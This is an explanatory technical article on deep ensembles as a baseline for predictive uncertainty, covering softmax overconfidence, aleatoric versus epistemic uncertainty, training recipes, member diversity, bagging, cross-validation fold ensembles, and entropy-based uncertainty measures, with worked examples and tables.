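# Deep Ensembles as a Baseline for Predictive Uncertainty, and Their Decision Boundaries on Toy Data

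## Why a network's confidence can mislead, and what a deep ensemble is

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that share one architecture and one training set but start training from different random weights. Each member predicts a probability for every class, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. Practitioners treat disagreement among members as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an easy way to get usable uncertainty estimates. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate it the gold standard in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

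### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of K classes. Its last layer outputs one number per class, the score (or logit), which can take any value. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives each class a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives the leading class 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. People usually call the largest probability the network's confidence.

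The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. With two classes, the scores are equal there and each class has probability one half. If the inputs are points in a plane, the boundary is a line or a curve. Confidence grows with the gap between the scores on either side of the boundary.

The softmax formula does not include the training data. Suppose the input is a single measurement x, all training examples lie between −2 and 2, and training has produced a score gap of 2x, so that the boundary is at zero. At x = 2, the edge of the data, the confidence is 0.98. The gap keeps growing linearly beyond the data, so at x = 10 it is 20 and the confidence is within about two parts in a billion of 1, even though the nearest example is at least eight units away. Softmax also has no output for "none of these", so a digit classifier given a picture of a shoe still labels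 it as a digit.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, described the same situation, in which a network assigns a point far from the data to class 1 with probability 1, and remarked that softmax outputs are often "erroneously interpreted as model confidence". Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, later proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, usually behave this way. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%.

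The network's confidence still ranked images quite well, even though it was useless as a probability. In the same experiment, real digits mostly got higher confidence than the noise images, so a randomly chosen digit outranked a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found this to be typical of image benchmarks. In their results, softmax confidence alone separates familiar from unfamiliar images with a success rate of 75% to 99%, compared with 50% for guessing, and methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

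Their explanation is that pictures of the plane give the wrong intuition about deep image networks. The later layers of such a network respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image tends to lack those features or combine them in odd ways, so the final activations are weaker and the scores are closer together. A point in the plane has no such features, and moving it away from the data only makes its coordinates larger. This filtering of unfamiliar images is a tendency and can fail. In their diagnostic tests, it failed most often because unfamiliar images overlapped with familiar ones in the last layer. Still, it is a good reason not to judge a method for images solely by its behaviour on a two-dimensional toy problem.

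### Overlapping classes and missing data

Suppose a scatter plot has a cloud of red points on the left and a cloud of blue points on the right, overlapping in the middle. Point A lies in the overlap and has plenty of neighbours, half red and half blue. Point B lies far outside both clouds and has no neighbours. A sensible classifier would be unsure at both points, for different reasons.

The uncertainty at A is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or overlap in the data, and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. The uncertainty at B is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge of the right function, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) draw a similar pair of pictures in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They also compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail.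 Someone who doesn't know Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but could find the word's meaning in a dictionary.

A single softmax network handles A well. Training pushes its probability towards one half there because the neighbours are evenly split between the two colours. At B, the network extends the pattern it fitted elsewhere, so its output depends on where B lies relative to the decision boundary and not on the absence of data. If B lies well to the right, the output may be 0.999 for blue. If B lies where the boundary extends past the data, the output will be close to 0.5.

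The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. More labeled data near B would help, while at A the options are to measure something new or accept the errors. Which kind of uncertainty is present also depends on how the problem is set up, and measuring a new feature can change it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap along one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added, although the model then needs more data to fit.

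The usual claim that "more data" reduces epistemic uncertainty also needs care. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Inputs can be 0 or 1, and every training example is at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on anything at 0. A million more examples at 0 therefore give no information about the label at 1, while one example at 1 determines it. Similarly, reducing the uncertainty at point B takes data from near B, and a larger sample of the two clouds may not help.

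Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty should measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives the example of a learner who has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if it means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but very low if it means the number of candidates left. Under a third definition, it depends on how well the training data supports the prediction. Deep ensembles measure disagreement. Much of the disappointment with them on toy data comes from people who have the third definition in mind and expect uncertainty to rise with distance from the training points.

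### How to score a predicted probability

Calibration means that stated confidence matches observed accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 and gets 80 of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. A classifier with a low calibration error isn't necessarily useful. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

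Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was more accurate than an older five-layer network, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They traced this overconfidence to the training objective, since a large network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still lower its loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the test probabilities got worse.

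Whether current networks share this fault depends on the network. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer designs, the MLP-Mixer and the vision transformer, were accurate and well calibrated. However, *ADS-C* (2026) calls modern networks systematically overconfident and reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for its classifier on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of the photograph set. That median alone is not strong evidence, because a classifier that gets most images right should be very confident on most of them. Detecting overconfidence requires comparing confidence with accuracy.

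Two other measures score each prediction separately, and lower is better for both. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. It has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), averaged over the classes. With two classes, the same three predictions score 0.01, 0.25 and 0.98, and the maximum is 1.

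NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. If an event happens 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 gives an average NLL of 0.61, and reporting 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.76. Classifiers normally train on NLL, under the name cross-entropy loss, so their training objective rewards accurate probabilities, at least on inputs like those in the training set.

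Inputs can differ from the training set in two ways. In dataset shift, the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same, as when a dirty camera lens blurs the photographs. Accuracy, calibration, NLL and the Brier score still apply, because a blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the training distribution, often from a class absent from the training set, like the shoe given to the digit classifier. None of the classifier's labels is correct for such an input, so we test whether the uncertainty score goes up.

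The standard measure for that is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The "nine times in ten" for digits against noise was an AUROC of 0.90, and it came from a network that was 91% confident on noise. A good AUROC therefore does not show that the confidence values are accurate as probabilities.

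### Averaging several networks

People were training and combining several networks long before they were concerned with uncertainty. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) showed that groups of similar networks could reduce the classification error that remained after careful tuning of a single network. For the next 25 years, people used ensembles mainly to gain some accuracy on benchmarks and in competitions.

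Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, then at DeepMind, asked whether averaging the networks' probabilities also made them reflect uncertainty more accurately. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this against the leading uncertainty methods. They trained several networks from different random starts (they suggested five), each with a proper scoring rule as its loss, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They also smoothed the predictions by training on slightly perturbed inputs, but treated this as optional.

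At point A in the scatter plot, each of five members has learned that the classes overlap, so each predicts about 0.5 and so does the average. At point B, there is no data to make the members agree. If three of them give blue 0.99 and two give it 0.01, the average is 0.60, even though every member is nearly certain. *JUCAL* (2026) uses the same contrast to tell aleatoric uncertainty in an ensemble, where all members are undecided, from epistemic uncertainty, where members are confident of different classes.

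The members may not disagree, however. All five may give blue 0.99 at B, and then the ensemble does too. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. The differences come from the randomness of training. Young proves that when every member fits the training set exactly, in the setting he studies, the variance among members is noise left over from the initial weights, at a scale fixed by a training setting. Whether this noise is large where it should be has to be tested for each kind of problem.

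In 2016 the main alternatives to deep ensembles were Bayesian methods. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights, updates it with the data, and averages predictions over all the weight settings that remain plausible. Exact calculation is infeasible, so practical methods approximate it. Variational Bayesian networks, such as the one in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, which usually doubles the number of parameters. Monte Carlo dropout, from Gal and Ghahramani, uses one trained network, switches off random units at prediction time, and averages the results of many passes.

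Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered their method as a simple, non-Bayesian baseline to compare with these. A new method must beat the baseline to justify its added complexity, and a baseline is most useful when it is easy to specify. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already proposed plain softmax confidence as a baseline, and five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to surpass. A deep ensemble is a stronger baseline and almost as easy to describe. It averages the predictions of five copies of the same network, each trained separately with the same loss. But five members need five times the computation and storage of one, so a single network that only matches the ensemble's performance is still an improvement.

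## Training the members and making them differ

A deep ensemble needs almost no new code, because a working training script for one network can be run five times with different random seeds. However, the ensemble improves on a single network only because its members differ. Those differences depend on choices that are easy to make without noticing, such as which examples each member trains on and when its training stops.

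### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give the procedure as a short algorithm:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and a proper scoring rule as its loss.
2. Give each of M networks its own random initial weights. The default is M = 5.
3. Train every network on the whole training set, with a separate random order of examples for each and no communication between them.
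4. Optionally, also train on slightly perturbed copies of the inputs.

For classification, step 1 requires no change because the usual cross-entropy loss is already a proper scoring rule. A poor loss would be a serious problem because averaging can cancel errors that differ between members, but not a bias they all learned from the same loss.

Because the members never interact, they can train at the same time on different machines. Training them separately can also make the ensemble more accurate than training them jointly on their averaged prediction, even though that is the prediction people will use. In *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015), an ensemble of four networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 reached 80.7% accuracy. When the four trained jointly to minimise the loss of their averaged probabilities, the ensemble reached only 77.1%, the same as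 a single network.

Step 4 is called adversarial training. For an input x with label y, it adds a second training example with the same label:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \, \ell(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient gives the direction to nudge each input value to increase the loss $\ell$, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the nudge. The default is 1% of the input's range, or 2.55 for pixel values between 0 and 255. Training on both the original and the nudged example makes the predictions smoother around each example. In the original experiments, this improved results on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it helped slightly with one network, but the benefit shrank as M grew. It made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks. Later descriptions of the method often leave out this step. For example, *On Joint Regularization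 and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) describes the common practice as training one architecture several times, changing only the initial weights and the order of examples.

### Regression needs a predicted variance

In regression the target is a number, such as a house price, and step 1 does require a change. A regression network usually outputs one number and trains on squared error, so it has no way to express how noisy the target is. In the recipe, it outputs two numbers, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution:

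$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma_\theta^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

A larger predicted variance reduces the squared-error term of the loss but increases the logarithm term. Suppose the prediction is off by 3. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 4.5 if the network predicted a standard deviation of 1, 1.6 if it predicted 3, and 2.3 if it predicted 10. The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is the mean squared error, so the network learns how noisy the target is in each part of the input space, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. To keep the variance positive, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the raw output $z$ through $\log(1 + e^z)$ and add a small minimum such as $10^{-6}$.

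A common shortcut is to train the members on squared error and treat the variance among their predictions as the uncertainty. This variance leaves out the noise in the data. If five members all forecast 20 degrees for tomorrow, their variance is zero, even if temperatures on such days typically vary by 3 degrees. On a dataset of songs and their release years, the shortcut's 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the test cases. On Boston house prices, the NLL was 17.3 for five squared-error networks and 10.6 for ten, compared with 2.6 for a single network that predicted its own variance and 2.4 for an ensemble of five such networks. The shortcut did as well as the full method on data about naval propulsion plants, probably because those data come from a simulator and contain hardly any noise.

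Predicting a variance sometimes makes the mean less accurate. On a building energy dataset, a five-member ensemble had a root mean squared error of 2.09 with the Gaussian loss and 1.61 with squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the less accurate mean in such cases to the Gaussian loss, which measures the fit of the whole predicted distribution and not just the mean. On a yacht dataset, the Gaussian loss gave the lower error, 1.58 against 2.78. A Gaussian is also the wrong shape for targets with frequent extreme values, and they suggest a heavy-tailed distribution for these.

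### Why random starts are enough

Averaging helps only if the members make different errors. Fredsgaard and Schmidt express this with a standard decomposition, which holds for squared error and cross-entropy:

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{ambiguity}$$

The ambiguity is never negative, and it is zero when all members predict the same thing. For squared error, it is the average squared distance between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. In classification, suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class. Their average NLL is 0.65, but the NLL of the averaged probability, 0.6, is 0.51. If both had predicted 0.6, averaging would not have lowered the NLL.

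Two training runs on the same data can differ only if training can reach more than one solution. Linear regression usually has only one because its loss has a single minimum, as Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. Every member therefore reaches the same solution wherever it starts. The same is true of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The members of such an ensemble agree everywhere, even far from the data.

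The loss of a neural network has many low regions, called basins, and the random start influences which one a run ends in. The resulting networks fit the training data about equally well but can differ on other inputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective*, investigated whether this explains the success of deep ensembles. They trained image classifiers from different random starts and saved each one at many points during training. They also made variants of a single trained network, for example by applying dropout or by drawing each weight from a Gaussian centred on the solution (a "diagonal Gaussian"). They compared networks by the angle between their weights and by the difference between their predictions.

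The weights of independently trained networks were nearly orthogonal. On SVHN images, the average divergence between predictions, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for networks saved during the same run, and 0.034 for samples from the diagonal Gaussian. Networks from the same run kept making similar predictions even when their weights had moved a long way.

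The networks' predictions are much better evidence that they differ than the angles between their weight vectors. Random vectors with millions of entries are nearly orthogonal, so the networks were already nearly orthogonal before training. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, also changes its weight vector without changing its predictions, so two networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

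Adding enough noise to a network's weights makes its predictions differ but ruins its accuracy, so Fort and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy against its diversity. They measured diversity as the share of test images on which the network's label differs from that of a reference network, divided by the network's error rate. They divided by the error rate because less accurate networks disagree more just by making more errors. With ten classes, two networks that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors disagree on about 19% of images, so the diversity is about 1.9. An exact copy has a diversity of 0. The variants around a single solution gained diversity only by losing accuracy, while independent runs were diverse and kept their full accuracy.

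### What later work changed in this picture

Several later papers tested parts of this explanation. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) asked whether the members need to be in separate basins. To test whether members shared a basin, they averaged the members' weights rather than their predictions. For independently trained networks on CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy by about 72 percentage points, so those networks were in different basins. They then trained one network for a short time, made five copies, and continued training each copy with the examples in a different order. Averaging the weights of these five changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

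The table gives the test accuracy of Lion and colleagues' networks. Both ensembles had five members and the same total training budget.

| Dataset | One network | Five in one basin | Five independent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.9% |

The ensemble in one basin gained about four-fifths as much as the ensemble with independent starts on CIFAR-10, but just over half as much on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Results on CIFAR-10 alone would therefore make independent starts look less useful than they are.

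Lion and colleagues also trained networks within one basin to imitate the members of an independently trained ensemble, and this narrowed the gap. A single basin therefore contains more variety than ordinary training finds there. According to one hypothesis, if networks are wide enough, their separate basins are copies of one another with the hidden units in a different order. If so, reordering the units should bring all the members into one basin. When Lion and colleagues tried this, averaging the weights still lowered accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 41 on CIFAR-100, even with the better of two alignment methods. Either the networks were too narrow for the hypothesis to apply or the alignment methods did not find the right order.

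Fort and colleagues considered the initial weights the main source of diversity and the order of examples a lesser one. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, isolated the sources of randomness in training and found that all of them had similar effects on diversity. Changing one bit in the initial weights was enough to produce a very different solution, which they attribute to training being unstable and amplifying any small difference. This fits with the shared basin of Lion and colleagues' five copies, if most of the instability comes early. Changing the order of examples has a large effect when the orders differ from the first step, but a smaller one after some epochs of common training. In practice, the seed normally changes both the initial weights and the order, so someone building an ensemble doesn't have to choose between them.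 Checking that the seed changes between runs is more important, because a script with a fixed seed can produce five nearly identical members.

Fort and colleagues also found some benefit from sampling several networks around each independent solution, which suggests making each member a Bayesian neural network. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* compares ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian ones across a range of datasets and architectures. Once the ensembles were large enough, those made of ordinary networks consistently did better on data like the training data. Any extra computation should probably go first to adding ordinary members.

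### Full data or bootstrap samples

Older ensemble methods, such as random forests of decision trees, usually give each member a different sample of the data. A bootstrap sample is N random draws, with replacement, from a dataset of N examples. The chance that a given example is never drawn is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as N grows. Each member trains on about 63% of the distinct examples, and the rest of its sample is duplicates. Training on bootstrap samples and combining the results is called bagging.

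Bagging is a good way to make members differ when the model has a single best solution, but with neural networks it usually hurts more than it helps. Lee and colleagues compared an ensemble trained from random starts on the full data with one that combined random starts and bagging. Accuracy was lower with bagging, falling from 80.7% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.5% to 61.7% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, one ensemble whose members had the same initial weights and differed only in their samples scored 55.0%, below the 58.9% of a single network.

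Lee and colleagues attributed bagging's lower accuracy to the missing examples, because accuracy fell by a similar amount when they trained on 63% of CIFAR-10 without duplicates. But missing data may not fully explain why bagging fails to help. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler baselines. Random initialization already supplies enough variety on these image tasks, and resampling apparently adds little useful variety.

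However, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that bootstrapping helps when some inputs have much noisier labels than others. They changed a quarter of the labels in half the CIFAR-10 classes and trained each of ten members on a random 75% or 90% of the examples. Bootstrapping clearly improved joint predictions, which are probabilities for the combined labels of several inputs. It improved predictions for single inputs only with the 90% samples. On the original, cleaner labels, it gave no advantage. Joint predictions matter when a system must choose what to try next, but most users of a classifier look at one input at a time.

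Bootstrap samples also produced the most diverse members in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026). Diversity, measured by how differently the members encoded patients internally, rose by 0.082 over a single model with bootstrapping and by 0.035 to 0.042 with three other strategies. This is a reason to try bootstrapping on clinical data, but greater diversity does not by itself make the uncertainty estimates more accurate, because members can also differ more when each has learned less.

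The training set is a random sample, and a different sample would have produced a different network. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, argue that members trained on identical data capture only the randomness of training and miss this uncertainty from finite data. They propose a parametric bootstrap, which keeps every input and simulates new target values from a fitted model. The missing uncertainty may be small in practice, since Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute most of the epistemic uncertainty in their experiments to the random seed. Training on the full data with different seeds is a sensible default, and bootstrapping is worth testing when the dataset is small or the noise is very uneven.

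### How many members, and how much regularisation

Using five members is a practical compromise with no deeper justification. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten.

Five members give only a rough measure of disagreement. If the members' predictions at some input follow a Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation calculated from M of them has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$, which is 35% for five members and 16% for twenty. Five members are usually enough if only the averaged prediction matters, but more are worthwhile if someone will act on the disagreement at individual inputs, for instance by sending the most disputed cases to an expert.

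Regularisation means any measure that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Two common forms are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training when the loss on a separate validation set stops improving. People normally tune both on one network and reuse the settings for every member, which ignores the ambiguity term. A member that overfits slightly has a higher individual loss, but if the members overfit in different ways, averaging their predictions cancels some of the error.

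Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared the best weight decay for one network with the best for an ensemble of four or eight networks on four tasks. The ensemble's best value was lower on three tasks and the same on the fourth. Using the lower value brought modest gains. Error fell from 19.2% to 18.5% on a task with molecular graphs and from 3.3% to 3.2% on a table of forest measurements, though calibration there became slightly worse. Tuning weight decay for the ensemble means training a whole ensemble for every candidate value, so they recommend starting from the best value for one network and trying a few slightly lower ones.

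Early stopping consistently gave lower error and NLL when all members stopped together, once the loss of their averaged prediction stopped improving, than when each member stopped at its own best point. The members then trained for longer and usually became less calibrated individually, but the ensemble's calibration was as good or better. Stopping together adds little overhead if the members train in parallel.

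Joint stopping requires validation examples that no member has trained on. Giving each member its own validation set uses the data more fully, because each member's validation examples help to train the others, but it leaves no examples for testing the whole ensemble fairly. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that separate validation sets consistently did worst in their early-stopping experiments, and they recommend one small set shared by all members. When data are scarce, each member can instead share half of its validation set with one other member and half with another, so that at least pairs of members can be tested together.

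### Cross-validation folds are not a deep ensemble

Cross-validation also gives each network its own validation set. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts, called folds, and trains five networks, each with a different fold held out for validation. Its purpose is to estimate accuracy on new data, but the five networks could also be used as a deep ensemble without further training.

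Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, found that this is common in medical image segmentation, where a network assigns every point of a scan to an organ, a tumour or the background. They checked 14 papers on uncertainty from 2020 to 2025. Ten claimed to use a deep ensemble, but seven of the ten had used cross-validation folds. nnU-Net, a standard software package in the field, by default trains five models, one for each cross-validation split, and averages their predictions.

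Each network in a five-fold ensemble trains on 80% of the data, and any two networks share only 60% of the dataset. Suppose the dataset has three scans with a rare kind of cyst, all in the same fold. Four networks learn to outline such cysts, while the fifth trains without any. On a new scan with a cyst, the fifth network may well disagree with the others. A doctor would take this as a sign that the training data are not enough to decide the case, when the disagreement arose because one network trained without the relevant examples.

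To find out how much this matters, Kirscher and colleagues compared five models trained on different folds with five trained on the full data from different seeds, keeping architecture, training length and all other settings the same. They used three datasets in which several experts had outlined each image: 19 pelvic MRI scans, 89 abdominal CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina. The table gives their results on familiar data, multiplied by 100, with the folds first and the seeds second.

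| Measure | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the experts' consensus (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Remaining error when disputed cases go to an expert (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
| Match between uncertainty and expert disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |

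The outlines were about equally accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the substitution. Calibration error was 7% to 13% lower with different seeds than with folds, a statistically significant difference on all three datasets. The fold ensembles matched expert disagreement slightly better on the CT scans and the retina photographs. On unfamiliar data, such as images from another hospital, neither kind of ensemble was consistently better.

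Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for calibration and failure detection, and folds for modelling disagreement between experts. The evidence is strongest for calibration. In failure detection, the deep ensemble led on every dataset, but the margins were small and not statistically significant. The folds matched the experts better by only about one point, and this may be because variation across folds happens to coincide with disagreement between experts, since a rare case can be missing from one fold and also be hard for experts to outline.

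The comparison also changed two things at once. The members of the deep ensemble all trained on the same data, and each had 25% more data than a member of the fold ensemble. Either difference could explain the better calibration. Training five seeds on the same 80% of the data would separate the two explanations. The result wouldn't change most users' choice, since someone training a real deep ensemble would use all the data.

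The folds have one practical advantage in that they already exist, whereas a deep ensemble takes five more full training runs. Kirscher and colleagues have released a small modification of nnU-Net that makes these runs easy to set up. They advise anyone who keeps the folds to say so, because "an ensemble of five networks" describes both methods.

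## Combining predictions and measuring uncertainty

After training, each of the M members turns an input x into K class probabilities, so a five-member ensemble with ten classes returns 50 numbers per input. A user needs to combine these into one prediction and a score for how much to trust it.

### Average, entropy and mutual information

The prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities for each class:

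$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

The ensemble applies the softmax to each member's scores, then averages the resulting probabilities. Averaging the scores first gives a different answer, because one very confident member can then outweigh the others. Suppose one member scores blue 10 higher than the other class, and a second member scores it 2 lower. The average gap of 4 gives blue a probability of 0.98, whereas averaging the two members' probabilities gives 0.56.

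Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log_2 K$ when all classes are equally likely, which is 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten. An ensemble has two natural entropies. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and average member entropy is the mean of the members' own entropies. The difference between them is the mutual information I:

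$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction is usually read as total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between the two, the mutual information, as epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is never negative, because the averaged prediction is at least as spread out as the members' predictions are on average. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) writes it as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's.

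The term "mutual information" comes from information theory. Suppose someone picks an ensemble member at random and draws a label from its predicted probabilities. The mutual information is the average number of bits the label provides about which member it came from. With five members, it therefore cannot exceed $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, even with a thousand classes.

The table works through four ensembles of five members with two classes, red and blue. All entropies are in bits.

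| Members' probabilities for blue | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.45, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the second row, a member that predicts 0.99 has entropy $-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 = 0.08$. A member that predicts 0.01 has the same entropy, so the average member entropy is 0.08. The averaged probability is 0.598, which has an entropy of 0.97. The difference between this entropy and the average member entropy is 0.89.

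The first row fits point A in the scatter plot, where the two clouds overlap, and the second fits point B, far from the data, if the members disagree there. Predictive entropy is nearly the same for both rows. It also does not separate the second row from the third, and neither does the vote share, the fraction of members that predict a given class, which is three-fifths for blue in both. Only the mutual information shows that members in the second row confidently predict opposite classes. In the last row every score is low, as it would be at point B if all five members were confident and wrong.

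Differences in units or ensemble size can distort a comparison of scores. Much software uses natural logarithms, which give entropies in nats rather than bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Using the same CIFAR-10 networks, Wimmer and colleagues found that mutual information was about 17% lower with five members than with ten, while the average member entropy barely changed. A small ensemble understates disagreement because its average prediction lies closer to its own members than a larger ensemble's average would, so a threshold chosen for five members needs resetting for ten.

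### Regression

In regression each member predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. The ensemble's mean $\mu_*(x)$ is the average of the members' means, and its variance follows from the law of total variance:

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

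Suppose five members forecast 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees for tomorrow, each with a standard deviation of 3. The ensemble's mean is 20. The members' average variance is 9 and the variance of their means is 2, so the total variance is 11 and the standard deviation is 3.3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report an ensemble's prediction as a single Gaussian with the mean and variance calculated this way. This Gaussian describes the ensemble poorly when the forecasts fall into two separate groups. If three members forecast 10 degrees and two forecast 30, the Gaussian is centred on 18, which is far from every member's forecast.

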